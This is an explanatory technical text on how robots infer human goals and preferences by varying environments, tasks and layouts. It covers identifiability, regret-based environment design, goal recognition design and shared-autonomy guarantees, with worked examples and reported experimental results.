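If the door now sticks half the time, the table for switching becomes ½I + ½X. Subtracting the left half of the matrix from the right half does not change its rank, and leaves the right half with zeros in the rows for staying and 0.45(X − I) in the rows for switching. The rows of X − I, (−1, 1) and (1, −1), are multiples of each other, so they add 1 to the rank. The total is 3, so the reward is identifiable up to a constant.

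The last two rows of the table show the difference in behaviour. The person who enjoys entering the study gets their 9 for trying the door. If it sticks, they are still in the hall and can try again, so they try more often than before. They try to leave the study less often, because an attempt still loses them 10 and now fails half the time. The person who enjoys being in the study hardly changes their behaviour.

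A door that sticks only 1% of the time also gives rank 3, but the term that distinguishes the rooms shrinks from 0.45(X − I) to 0.009(X − I). Errors in the observed frequencies then affect the answer at least fifty times as much. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* warns that such errors are inevitable in practice, so the two environments must differ enough for the equations to give a stable answer.

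The robot also has to estimate how often the door sticks. Rolland and colleagues' condition for approximately known environments requires this estimate to be within about one percentage point of the true probability. Estimating it that closely by counting would take roughly 7,000 observed attempts. The condition is cautious, though, since the true rank is 3 if the door sticks at all.

### Differences in patience and deadlines

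The robot can sometimes get the same information while the rooms stay the same. Rolland and colleagues prove that watching two people with the same goals but different, known discount factors can be enough in a single environment. Their condition holds for the two rooms with a working door. But a robot that watches only one person can't change how patient that person is.

A deadline may be more useful to the robot. Suppose a person has to leave the building after a fixed number of steps, and the robot knows how much it matters to them where they finish. The value of later steps affects every choice except the last, so the person's behaviour can change as the deadline approaches. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proves that, under certain conditions, these changes identify the reward up to a constant in a single environment.

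In one such case, every action has only one possible outcome, the person can stay in their starting state, and they can reach every other state within d steps. A deadline of at least d + 1 steps is then enough, which is two steps for the two rooms with a working door. The robot would have to watch many such visits to estimate how the person's choices depend on the time left, and the person's reward for each action must not change as the deadline approaches.

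### What the results assume

The two-environment results assume that the observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the noise level β, and that the person's goals don't change.

Given enough recordings, the robot can estimate the dynamics by counting where each action leads. But the person must know the dynamics too. Someone who hasn't noticed that the door has started to stick will keep acting as if it worked, and the robot will draw the wrong conclusion about their goals. A wrong discount factor also distorts the inferred goals, because γ multiplies the future values in every equation. As in the tray example, the robot can't combine the equations if β changes between environments.

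The assumption about goals requires the immediate reward for each action in each state to stay the same across environments. Suppose the person gets the reward of 9 for reaching the study, and nothing if the door sticks. If the door sticks half the time, the average reward for trying the door falls to 4.5. The person's goals have not changed, but equations that assume a constant reward for trying the door will give the wrong answer.

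The robot can detect some of these failures because the two rooms give it four equations for three unknown quantities, which leaves one equation as a check. The check uses the log-odds of trying the door, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of trying and the probability of staying. The log-odds in the hall and in the study must add up to the same total in both environments. For both people in the table, the total is −1, apart from rounding. If the person became more careless when the door began to stick, so that β fell from 1 to 0.5, the total would change to −0.5. The robot could then infer that an assumption had failed, but not which one.

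### Choosing environments by the cost of a mistake

Some differences between rewards have little effect on what the robot should do, so rearranging a room to resolve them would be wasteful. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) therefore choose environments by how badly the robot could perform with its current knowledge.

Their measure is regret, the amount of reward that a policy loses compared with the best policy for the true reward. The robot doesn't know the true reward, so it averages the regret over all the candidates, weighted by their current probabilities. This average is the Bayesian regret. For each environment, the robot finds the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret, which is its best compromise between the candidates. It then asks the person to demonstrate the task in the environment where even the best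 compromise does worst. In symbols, it chooses the environment T that achieves

max over T of min over π of (Bayesian regret of π in T).

Suppose the robot thinks a person is equally likely to want the desk or the window, and that reaching the right one is worth 1. If the desk is at the window, one route reaches both and the regret is zero. If they are at opposite ends of the room, either choice is wrong half the time and the regret is 0.5. If a wall blocks both, neither can be reached and the regret is again zero. The robot chooses the room where the desk and the window are far apart, because the two goals require different routes there and the person's route will help show which one they want.

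As the blocked room shows, this rule has an advantage over choosing layouts at random, which may produce rooms where the person can't do the task at all. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove a stopping condition. If the highest regret across all the available environments falls to zero, a robot that acts on the average of its remaining candidate rewards will behave optimally in all of those environments. The robot may still not have identified the reward, and a later section discusses when such partial knowledge is enough.

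The first test of the method used a maze with three goal squares and several strips of lava. The learner could move obstacles but not the goals or the lava, and it saw two demonstrations in each of three mazes. It found all three goals and at least most of the lava. When it saw all its demonstrations in one fixed maze, it found only the nearest goal, because the expert had no reason to go to the others. It also missed some of the goals when the three mazes were random. The comparison illustrates the method well, but the random mazes shown are only examples of what chance can produce.

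A second set of tests used a continuous maze and three simulated bodies: a one-legged hopper, a running "half-cheetah" and a swimmer. Each method learned from 50 demonstrations. The methods that used several environments could choose from 20. The maze environments differed in their walls, and the simulated-body environments differed in gravity and body features. The table gives average scores and standard errors in ten unseen environments, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

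| Task | Environments chosen by regret | Environments chosen at random | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 |
| Half-cheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 |

For the hopper and the half-cheetah, seeing several environments improved the result, but choosing them carefully did not improve it further. Careful choice did help in the maze and for the swimmer, although the swimmer's scores varied widely. A robot does not always have to learn the reward. On the swimmer task, two methods that simply copied the expert scored 110 and 130, because the copied movements still worked when gravity and the body changed.

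In the continuous maze, Kleine Buening and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations. Extra demonstrations in the original environment did not significantly improve the learner's score. When the learner moved to a new environment after every five demonstrations, its score rose steadily and levelled off at about 65 after 25 demonstrations. The theory predicts this pattern when the layout is what limits learning. However, the method needs more computation as rounds are added, because the number of policies it must optimise grows with the square of the number of rounds.

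### Demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops

A robot could also ask the person questions instead of moving the furniture. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove that questions about one environment may not be enough, however many the robot asks. In their model, the person can demonstrate the task, compare two paths, correct the robot's path or press an emergency stop. The model treats the reward as a weighted sum of features, and each piece of feedback shows that one path is at least as good as another.

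The argument follows from the rank test, because all four kinds of feedback depend on differences between the features of feasible paths. In layout 1, where the cup stood beside the laptop, the person could put all three routes in order of preference and still not show which object they wanted to avoid. Another environment helps if it raises the combined rank.

Within one environment, the best kind of feedback depends on how much of it the robot can get. Larian and colleagues found that demonstrations narrowed down the possible weights most when feedback was limited to a few pieces. Each demonstration implies that the chosen action beats every alternative at each step, while a comparison gives only one inequality. In their example, comparisons narrowed the weights almost as much as demonstrations after about 15 to 20 questions. With unlimited feedback, comparisons do better, since they can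 also rank two poor paths that an optimal person would never demonstrate. This advantage assumes that the person never errs. A Boltzmann-rational person sometimes demonstrates poor paths too, and how often each path appears shows how the person ranks it.

The researchers then built a teacher that chooses both the environments and the feedback. It first lists every inequality that any feedback in any training environment could provide. It then adds environments one at a time, always choosing the one that covers the most remaining inequalities, until all are covered. It selects feedback within those environments in the same way. The researchers tried it on two kinds of small grid, one with lava, using 50 layouts of each and setting ten aside for testing.

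With this teacher, for all four kinds of feedback, the learner had zero regret in the unseen layouts of the plain grid and almost none in those of the lava grid. Random teaching with the same amount of feedback left more regret. The teacher needed an average of 4.3 layouts for demonstrations in the plain grid and 12.0 for emergency stops in the lava grid. Random teaching used more, 5.2 and 15.0, so most of its disadvantage must have come from which layouts and questions it used.

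The experiments show that a few well-chosen layouts can contain enough information, but a robot that has to discover what a person wants would probably need more. The teacher already knew the true reward and could work out which feedback would be informative, and the feedback contained no errors.

### What a robot in a home could change

A household robot can make very few changes to a person's environment. It can't turn the study into a trap or send the person to a random room. It also can't change gravity, which Kleine Buening and colleagues did in their simulations. Making a door stick or a floor slippery would be informative, but also annoying or dangerous.

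The robot can move light objects, shut a door or leave a box in a corridor. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that relocating objects and adding obstacles can take little effort. Small changes like these were enough in the tray example. The robot can check whether a change would raise the combined rank before making it. If several changes would work, it should prefer one that produces differences much larger than its measurement errors and causes the person little trouble.

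The robot also has to keep the number of changes small. Few people would accept 25 rearrangements of their living room so that a robot can apply Amin and Singh's greedy rule, and the robot would rarely see what the person would do from every spot. Three layouts with a few demonstrations in each would be more realistic. People also need time to adjust to a new layout, so their walks on the first day may reflect old habits.

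Often the robot can wait for the environment to change. A delivery blocks the hall, somebody moves a chair to clean behind it, or a family member takes the laptop into another room. Rolland and colleagues note that one person in a changing environment can provide the same information as several people in different environments, provided that the person adapts and their reward stays the same. The robot must record the layout along with each walk, because pooling the walks as though they came from one room loses the information about which routes were available each time.

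Waiting works only if the relevant part of the environment changes. Rawat and Rust (2026) give an example from Denmark in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods from economics and machine learning. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied little. Past purchases therefore give little direct evidence of what people would do under a much lower tax, so economists had to predict it from a model of drivers' preferences. A robot has the same problem, however long it waits, if the cup and the laptop always stand together.

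## Arranging a workspace so that goals show early

A robot that has to pass someone the right tool within a few seconds usually has a short list of things the person might want. It must identify which one early enough to help, but it doesn't need the weights of a reward function to do so. The rank test shows whether the robot can distinguish the goals at all, but not how soon. When two cubes are in line with the person's shoulder, for example, the robot identifies the goal too late to help. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) proposed measuring this delay for a given layout and then changing the layout to shorten it, before anyone enters the workspace.

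### Worst-case distinctiveness

Their example is an airport hall with one entrance and two gates, one for domestic and one for international flights. A passenger on a shortest path to either gate can walk four steps straight ahead before turning left or right. The worst-case distinctiveness (WCD) of a layout is the length of the longest beginning that shortest paths to different goals can share, which is 4 here. One barrier in front of the entrance makes passengers turn at once, which reduces the WCD to 0 without lengthening the walk to either gate.

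A slightly larger example shows how the WCD is calculated. Take a floor of 6 × 6 squares, with coordinates from 0 to 5, on which a person moves one square at a time and never diagonally. They start at (0,0) and want to reach either (3,5) or (5,3). Each goal is 8 steps away, and a shortest path only goes right or up. As long as neither coordinate has passed 3, the person can still reach either goal by a shortest path. Someone who walks to (3,3) therefore hides their goal for 6 of their 8 steps, and the WCD is 6.

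A table covering the 16 squares whose coordinates both lie between 1 and 4 would leave only the outer ring open. A person going to (3,5) then walks up the left edge and along the top, which takes 5 + 3 = 8 steps. A person going to (5,3) walks along the bottom and up the right edge, which also takes 8 steps. Their first steps differ, so the WCD is 0, and neither walks further than before.

The WCD describes the worst case, and people often reveal their goals sooner. If the person on the empty floor picks at random among the 56 shortest paths to their goal, only 20 of those paths go through (3,3), and the goal stays hidden for 5 steps on average. The measure also counts a goal as hidden until it is certain. Ten of the 56 shortest paths to (3,5) begin with three steps up, but only one of the 56 to (5,3) does. A robot that initially thought the two goals equally likely would be about 91% sure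 of (3,5) after seeing those three steps, but the goal would still count as hidden under the WCD. If the person instead zigzags to (3,3), the odds are exactly even after six steps.

*WoRD* (2026), which presents a method for recognising which of several known waypoints somebody is heading for, still uses the measure to explain why paths to different goals can look alike for so long.

### Searching for a helpful change

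To compute the WCD, Keren and colleagues imagine two walkers who set out together, one for each goal. A planning program adds up their steps, subtracts a small discount for each step they take side by side, and finds the routes with the lowest total. The point where the walkers part gives the WCD. The discount has to be too small to make a detour worthwhile. On the empty floor, 0.1 per shared step is small enough, because any detour would add more than it saved. The total there is 16 if the two walk separately and 15.4 if they share the first six steps. With more than two goals, the program repeats the calculation for each pair and takes the largest result, so eight objects require 28 calculations.

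The search for a better layout works by removing moves, as a barrier does. It starts from the existing room and adds one removal at a time. Two facts keep it manageable:

- A removal can help only if it interrupts the pair of paths that currently share the longest beginning. The search can ignore every other removal.
- Removals never create a shorter path. If some combination has already lengthened the best path to any goal, the search can drop it and everything built on it.

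Among the layouts that reach the lowest WCD, the method chooses one with the fewest removals.

In tests with a time limit of 30 minutes per problem, this search finished 95% of the problems in a grid-navigation set, whereas trying every combination finished 9%. The search found an improvement in 21% of these problems and in 47% of a second set of grid problems, with an average reduction of a little over three steps in both sets. It found improvements less often in problems about logistics (14%) and stacking lettered blocks (9%). The search ran out of time on some of the other problems, and some may have had nothing to improve. The results suggest that an improvement like the table, which adds no steps for anyone, is often unavailable.

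Moving a table blocks some squares and opens others. An opened square can create new shortest paths, so neither shortcut in the search is safe any longer. Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) allow both kinds of change in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*. They computed the WCD of 150,000 random grids and trained a neural network to predict it from the layout. Their program then repeatedly makes the change that should lower the WCD most, according to the network's gradient. On 13 × 13 grids, where the older search could not finish a single case within an hour, the program reduced the WCD more than a rule that always took the best single change. The network's squared error averaged about 0.18, so its typical error was less than half a step. A robot could use such a network to find a promising layout and then compute the exact WCD for that layout alone.

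### People who stray and actions that fail

All of this assumed a person who always takes a best path. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* first extended the work to people who don't, either out of carelessness or to hide where they are going. The designer sets a limit on how much longer than the best path a person's route may be, and the WCD becomes the longest beginning shared by any two permitted routes to different goals.

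A change that works when everyone takes the shortest route can fail when people stray from it. *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) lets passengers in the airport example take up to two extra steps. The WCD then rises to 6, the single barrier no longer reduces it, and it takes three barriers to bring it back to 0.

The same thing happens on the 6 × 6 floor. Three posts, on (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3), separate perfect walkers as well as the table does, because a best path to (5,3) that starts upwards would have to cross the diagonal at one of those squares. The posts take up three squares instead of 16, so a search that counts blocked squares would select them. But a person with two steps to spare can go round the last post through (4,4), which is two steps from either goal. They reach (4,4) after 8 steps with their goal still hidden, and the WCD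 for such a person is also 8 on an empty floor, so the posts don't reduce it. With the table in place, the wrong way round takes 12 steps, which is too long for somebody with two steps to spare. Their first step still reveals their goal unless they turn back after setting off. The table fails only for a person willing to walk four extra steps, who can head for (5,3) by way of (3,5) and look like somebody going to (3,5) until they walk past it.

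Actions can also turn out differently than intended. Wayllace, Hou and colleagues give the example of slipping wheels in *Goal Recognition Design with Stochastic Agent Action Outcomes*. Suppose somebody in a powered wheelchair starts at the corner of the table, and each move goes the wrong way along the edge 10% of the time. A first move to the right now gives odds of only 9 to 1 that they want (5,3), and a second raises the odds to 81 to 1. Because one move no longer identifies the goal with certainty, the designer has to work with averages.

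Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh (2017) reported in *New metrics and algorithms for stochastic goal recognition design problems* that the measure's formal definition in the first version, published a year earlier, did not match the intuitive idea behind it. According to a later survey by Keren, Gal and Karpas, also called *Goal Recognition Design*, the corrected measure is the largest expected cost a person can incur before their goal is clear. The 2017 paper also introduced an expected-case version that gives likelier goals more weight, which suits a kitchen where somebody makes tea every morning and soup twice a year. Wayllace and Yeoh (2022), in *Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems with Suboptimal Agents*, cover the case where outcomes are uncertain and people make at most a fixed number of poor choices.

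A fixed allowance of mistakes is a crude picture of a person, since people tend to go wrong in systematic ways. Kasumba and colleagues therefore learned a model from data. They had 200 online workers play navigation games on 6 × 6 grids and trained a network on the moves of 160 of them. For workers it had not seen, the network predicted 84% of moves, while the assumption that people take the shortest path predicted 71%. (Not all of the missing 29% need be mistakes. Where two moves are equally good, a model that has to name one of them will sometimes name the other.)

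The researchers then altered 30 random grids, making up to 20 changes to each, and recruited another 200 workers to play on them. Each worker saw one of four versions: the original grids, grids from a simpler search, grids designed for shortest-path walkers, or grids designed for the learned model. On the grids designed for the learned model, workers with different goals shared the fewest moves, and a standard Bayesian program inferred their goals most accurately. This is good evidence that the model of the person matters when choosing a layout, at least for people steering a marker on a screen towards an assigned goal.

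### Rearranged cubes and projected barriers

A reach has no separate steps to count, so Tung and Roncone score a tabletop layout by the probabilities that a robot would assign to the objects during a reach. For each object the person might be reaching for, they take a partial path towards it and compute the probability that each object is the target. If the true target is the most likely, the score is how much its probability exceeds that of the next most likely object. If another object is the most likely, the layout gets a penalty that grows with the length of the path observed, because a late mistake is worse than an early one. The total covers every order in which the person could do the parts of the task and every object they might want next. The robot can move the objects and add virtual obstacles, which are barriers that the person sees through an augmented-reality headset and agrees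 not to reach across.

There are too many layouts to try them all, so the program uses a search method called MAP-Elites. It groups layouts by kind (for example, by number of obstacles), keeps the best one found so far in each group, and makes small changes to those to create new candidates. Keeping many different layouts makes the search less likely to get stuck on a mediocre one.

The first study used *Overcooked*, a cooking game on a grid. After a training round, twenty online participants made three soups in each of four kitchens. One kitchen was of middling quality among 1,000 random ones, one minimised walking, one maximised the new score and one balanced walking against the score. The robot's predictions were at least as accurate in the kitchen with the highest score as in any other kitchen, and in most cases significantly more accurate, except when the person had completed about 30%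 of a walk. The researchers explain that the optimiser's penalty for errors grows with distance, so it favoured a layout that reduced later errors even if it allowed early ones.

In the second study, 12 participants built an arrangement of cubes together with a Sawyer robot arm. Each made eight reaches in each of four conditions. The baseline sorted the cubes by colour and shape, and the other three optimised the cube positions, the virtual barriers or both. With both optimised, the robot predicted which cube a person was reaching for significantly more accurately than in the baseline during the first half of the reach. The prediction model also needed fewer training examples, reaching about 90% accuracy with half of the data.

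The barriers seem to have helped more than rearranging the cubes. Compared with the baseline, moving the cubes alone reduced the total variance of the learned hand paths by about 17%, barriers alone by 45% and both together by 61%. Less variance doesn't always mean better prediction, since a hand can follow the same narrow path to two cubes. The barriers also depend on a headset and on the person's cooperation. The study tested only 12 people, mostly of student age, on a short task, so it is unclear whether the benefit would last. The researchers suggest testing whether people still need the barriers after practice.

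### A margin that allows for noise

The 2024 score uses one expected path to each object and ignores how far a real hand might stray from it. In *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees*, Tung, Gupta and colleagues (2026) account for this uncertainty when choosing a layout. They study shared autonomy, in which a person steers a robot arm with a joystick and the robot takes over once it is confident which object the person wants. They model the user as pushing straight towards the object at each moment, with some random error.

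The robot gives each object a cost, which is the distance the gripper has travelled so far plus the distance that would remain to that object. The distance travelled is the same for every object, so the cost difference between an alternative and the true object comes down to how much further away the alternative now is. With equal prior probabilities, the Boltzmann model turns the difference into a margin:

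margin = ln(P(true object) / P(alternative)) = β × cost difference.

A positive margin means that the robot favours the true object over that alternative. Random steering errors make the gripper's final position uncertain, which makes the margin uncertain too. Tung and colleagues approximate the margin by a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. To get s, they calculate how strongly a small displacement of the gripper would change the cost difference and multiply by the expected size of the displacement.

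The designer then chooses α, the acceptable probability of picking the wrong object, and divides it equally among the alternatives. With M objects there are M − 1 of them, so each may overtake the true object with a probability of at most α/(M − 1). The condition for this is that the slack is positive, where

slack = m − z × s,

and z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α/(M − 1). If the slack is positive for every alternative, the robot ranks the true object first with a probability of at least 1 − α. Finally, the program looks for the layout whose smallest slack, over every possible true object and every alternative to it, is as large as possible.

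Suppose β is 5, the cost difference is 0.3 and s is 0.5. There are three objects and α is 0.05. The mean margin is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. Each of the two alternatives gets a share of 0.025, for which z is 1.96, so the slack is

1.5 − 1.96 × 0.5 = 0.52.

If both alternatives are at least this well separated from the true object, the 95% guarantee holds. If the objects stood closer together, so that the cost difference was 0.15 and s stayed the same, the slack would be 0.75 − 0.98 = −0.23 and the guarantee would no longer hold. Each alternative would rank above the true object about 6.7% of the time, so the same reasoning would still give a guarantee of a correct ranking in at least 87% of reaches.

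A robot can rank the true object first and still not be confident enough to help. In the case with a slack of 0.52, a margin of 1.5 over both alternatives gives the true object a probability of only 69%. The robot in the simulations takes over at 90%, which would need a margin of about 2.9. The guarantee also applies at the end of the observed movement and sets no limit on how long the robot must wait, which is what the WCD measures.

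The result also depends on modelling the user's errors as independent from one moment to the next, so that they largely cancel. With the simulated user's settings, the gripper travels about 25 cm in five seconds and drifts only about 1.5 cm in each direction. It would drift much further if the user always pulled the joystick a little to the left. The normal approximation also fails close to an object, where a slip of a centimetre can reverse the object's direction from the gripper.

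With this cost function, an object 30 cm away has odds of about 4.5 to 1 over one 60 cm away before the person has touched the joystick, because it is nearer. The formula in the 2024 study avoids this by comparing each path with the best path from the starting position.

### What the simulations found

Tung and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tabletops. For each, they compared 30 random layouts with the best one found by the search, which took about 6 to 15 minutes of computing. They measured path efficiency with a ratio that also counted turning the gripper. The table reproduces the results from the paper's table, with the slack for the optimised layout.

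| Scene | Objects to choose from | Slack | Accuracy, random → optimised | Seconds to inference, random → optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple breakfast | 2 | 8.03 | 92% → 100% | 6.1 → 5.4 |
| Desk | 3 | 4.68 | 91% → 100% | 6.9 → 9.4 |
| Breakfast | 3 | 5.14 | 100% → 100% | 9.9 → 9.5 |
| Kitchen preparation | 3 | 6.07 | 93% → 100% | 7.7 → 5.1 |
| Meal assembly | 5 | 1.74 | 88% → 100% | 12.5 → 10.6 |
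| Cluttered table | 8 | −0.99 | 25% → 54% | 10.9 → 9.6 |

Wherever the slack was positive, the robot identified every object correctly, as the theory predicts. With eight objects, even the best layout had a negative slack, so there was no 95% guarantee, and the robot was wrong almost half the time. Adding alternatives makes the statistical requirement only modestly stricter, since z rises from 1.64 with two objects to 2.45 with eight. The main difficulty was presumably fitting the objects into an area of 55 by 90 cm, at least 12 cm apart and without one blocking another as seen from the gripper.

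The text of the paper contradicts this table in several places. In the desk scene (Med-A), the optimised layout slows inference from 6.9 to 9.4 seconds according to the table, but speeds it up from 7.2 to 4.1 seconds according to the text. The numbers for kitchen preparation also differ, although both versions show a gain. For the cluttered-table scene, the text gives an accuracy of 67% for random layouts and 97% for the optimised one. Both versions show a gain of about 30 percentage points with eight objects, but the resulting accuracy is high enough to use in only one of them. The numbers may come from different runs. Until the researchers correct them, the claim that the layout improves accuracy is better supported than any claim about speed, and the desk scene supports no conclusion about speed.

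The simulated user also steered in a straight line with the kind of random error that the guarantee assumes, so the experiment tests the calculation more than the assumptions. A real person may swing wide to avoid knocking over a bottle, or change their mind halfway. People also don't lay a breakfast table at random, so the natural comparison is with an arrangement that a person would choose, such as putting all the tea bags together. Tung and colleagues set up three scenes with a real robot arm, for making tea, sorting LEGO bricks and feeding somebody dessert, but they present these as demonstrations and plan to do user studies later.

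### What a rearrangement costs the person

The rule that no best path may get longer protects people from longer routes in the airport and on the 6 × 6 floor. The tabletop methods have no such rule, and their scores reward layouts that spread objects apart, so a layout can make the robot's task easier by putting the milk at the far end of the table. A designer could limit the length of each reach or include effort in the score, as Tung and Roncone did when they balanced legibility against walking in the kitchen. Whether getting help a few seconds earlier is worth a longer reach depends on how often the person reaches and how much the robot does afterwards.

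Longer reaches can also change what the person chooses, although every method here treats the goal as fixed before the person moves. Somebody who mildly prefers the biscuits to the grapes may take the grapes if the biscuits are now 40 cm further away. The robot will then have recognised the goal correctly, but because its own layout led to that choice, it should not record a lasting preference for grapes.

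People usually have reasons for where they keep things. Keeping tea bags together makes them easy to find and compare, and separating them to help the robot makes the person search more. Virtual barriers add clutter, and Tung and Roncone suggest that complicated layouts may make the task more mentally demanding. This burden could recur in longer tasks. The 2026 demonstrations optimise only the objects relevant to the current stage, which gives a better layout for each stage but may mean moving things again for the next.

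The case for moving furniture in a home is strongest where early recognition prevents harm. Keren and colleagues describe a smart home that monitors a resident with a disability, with the furniture placed so that the system can tell early when the resident is heading for a hot oven. But a moved chair may be most dangerous to a resident who finds their way by memory or touch, so the robot should ask before moving anything and accept a refusal.

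A resident may also object to having their goals easily identified. Kasumba and colleagues warn that better models of people could serve unethical surveillance. A layout that shows goals early reveals them to everybody watching, and a person visiting a clinic or shopping for a present may want to keep their goal hidden. The same survey points out that people can use the WCD themselves to find the route that hides their destination longest.

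Some alternatives don't require moving the furniture. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) considers an observer who can place one monitor. Even when the monitor detects nothing, the observer learns that the goal whose paths run past it is less likely. This helps a robot that can't see the whole floor, but not one that already sees every step to (3,3). *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025) changes the rewards so that different kinds of agent respond in visibly different ways. The survey also lists work in which the observer reveals information to people who know only part of their surroundings, which can be as simple as putting up a sign to the gates.

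If the robot does rearrange things, it should test each candidate layout under several models of the person, because a layout that suits one model can fail under another. The three posts were the most efficient solution for perfect walkers but useless for anybody willing to take two extra steps. The robot could score layouts for a careful person, a careless one and one who keeps to old habits, then choose a layout that does acceptably for all of them. MAP-Elites makes this choice easier because it produces many layouts to compare, between 374 and 400 for each scene in the 2026 simulations. The person could then pick the one they would most like to live with from the best of these.

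## Varying the task and the scene the person judges

A robot can learn more about a person's preferences by watching them do different tasks, even if the room stays the same. Suppose a kitchen has a short route past a laptop and a longer one that avoids it, and a person carrying drinks takes the longer route. This doesn't show whether they dislike going near the laptop a little or a lot. If they still go the long way when the toast is burning, the dislike is probably strong. If they switch to the short route, it is weaker than their wish to save the toast. The robot can learn how strong the lasting preference is because each task requires the person to weigh it against something different.

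### A known task and an unknown lasting preference

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) models a person who faces a series of tasks and in each one maximises the sum of two rewards, R and θ (theta). The robot knows R, which changes from task to task, but has to learn θ, which stays the same. When a car parks itself, for example, R rewards getting into the space, while θ includes courtesy, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars.

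For each new task, the robot proposes a policy. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than a tolerance ε, the person is surprised and demonstrates what they would have done. Otherwise the robot learns nothing, because the person does not respond.

Knowing R also fixes the scale of θ. When the whole reward was unknown, multiplying it by ten did not change optimal behaviour. With R known, multiplying θ alone by ten can change it, because the person weighs θ against R. Amin and colleagues prove that two lasting rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour in every task exactly when they differ by the same constant in every state.

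If a person is Boltzmann-rational, adding a known task reward also lets an observer infer β. Suppose the log odds of choosing route B over route A are 2, and they rise to 4 when the task adds a known reward of 1 to route B. Then β is 2, and the person's lasting preference for B is worth 1. This works only if the person is equally careful in both tasks, and they may be less careful when one is urgent, such as when toast is burning.

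### When the robot chooses the tasks

Suppose every lasting reward lies between −1 and 1, bare floor counts as 0, and the window is worth 0.3. From the window, the person can stay or step onto bare floor and remain there. In the first task, the task reward R is zero everywhere. The person stays, so the window is worth at least 0. The second task subtracts 0.5 for each time step at the window. Staying is now worth 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the person leaves, which shows that the window is worth less than 0.5. Each further task halves the remaining interval, as the gambles did in Amin and Singh's earlier algorithm, and seven tasks locate the value to within 0.01. The robot can subtract a different amount at every square, so the same seven tasks find the value of every square. The number of tasks grows in proportion to log(1/ε) and doesn't depend on the number of states. The earlier algorithm needed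 about 20 environments for 100 squares, because it had no known task reward to use as a scale.

A household robot can't do this, because it would have to convince the person that standing at the window carries a penalty of exactly 0.5. The algorithm also needs an unusual room where one step from any square leads to the same patch of floor.

### When the tasks simply arrive

More often, the day's work determines the tasks. The robot then acts on its best guess and learns from surprises. In the window example, with ε at 0.05, the robot initially allows any value from −1 to 1 and acts on the midpoint, 0.

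1. A task charges 0.5 for each time step at the window. The robot's guess implies leaving, and the person would leave too, so there is no surprise.
2. A task charges 0.2. The robot leaves, although staying is worth 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The person objects, and the robot discards everything below its midpoint. The new midpoint is 0.5.
3. A task charges 0.4. The robot stays, which loses 0.1. After this surprise it discards everything above 0.5, and its midpoint becomes 0.25.

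From now on, the robot will make the wrong choice only for charges between 0.25 and 0.3, and it will lose at most 0.05 each time. It will never surprise the person at the window again, even though it still considers any value from 0 to 0.5 possible.

With d unknown weights, the remaining candidates fill an ellipsoid, and the robot acts on its centre. After a surprise, the robot knows that the true reward favours the person's policy over its own, whereas the centre did not. These two facts define a flat cut through the centre, with the true reward on one side. The robot keeps that side and fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around it. For three weights, each surprise removes at least 12% of the volume. Amin and colleagues use this shrinkage to prove that the number of surprises is at most

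2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / ε).

For ε = 0.1, the limit is about 100 surprises with three weights and more than 1,000 with ten. These limits hold even for the worst possible order of tasks, so a robot in an ordinary kitchen would probably surprise people much less often. But for any algorithm, the worst-case number of surprises grows at least in proportion to d × log(1/ε), because the tasks may test one weight at a time, with task rewards that force the robot to guess.

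The limit on surprises doesn't guarantee that the robot will identify θ. If the person does the same job every day, the robot can copy the first demonstration and never learn anything else. When the robot surprises them, real people show a single path, not a whole policy. If they start again from the beginning, they may never reach the place where the robot went wrong, so Amin and colleagues have them start there. The robot needs to average over many such paths, which raises the limit on surprises by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

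### What a new task can reveal in the same room

Changing the task reward R doesn't give the person any new routes, so any direction that the rank test finds hidden stays hidden. Amin and colleagues use a score called the spread, which is zero when a direction is hidden, and prove that the possible error in the weights is inversely proportional to it. Each layout in the tray example has a spread of zero, since three routes can't vary in three independent ways. With the cup beside the laptop, the robot still couldn't tell which of them the person avoids, however urgent the errand.

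A different errand can help if it brings in different routes. In layouts 1 and 2, the robot couldn't separate the weight for length from the weight for the laptop, because the shorter routes always passed closer to the laptop. Suppose that in layout 2 the person sometimes starts from the back door, and from there the longer of two routes, with features (2, 2, 0), goes past the laptop, while the shorter has features (1, 0, 0). The difference, (1, 2, 0), is the same one the robot got from layout 3 by moving the laptop. It raises the combined rank to 3 with all the furniture in place.

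In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) apply the same idea to rules that hold in every task, such as not breaking plates. If an expert could earn more reward by taking a shortcut but doesn't, a rule probably forbids it. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot whose experts avoided the walls of a maze. The learner could pass through the walls and had to work out where they were. From one task, it inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks, but from all ten together it approximately recovered the maze. Inferring the walls separately for each task and then combining the results did not work.

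Exact identification is much more demanding. In the general case that Kim and colleagues analyse, it requires as many different expert policies as there are pairs of states and actions, and the rule has to constrain every one of those experts. With 100 squares and five actions each, it would take 500 policies. They consider this goal too strong and instead prove that a learner who has seen enough tasks will behave safely, on average, in new tasks of the same kind.

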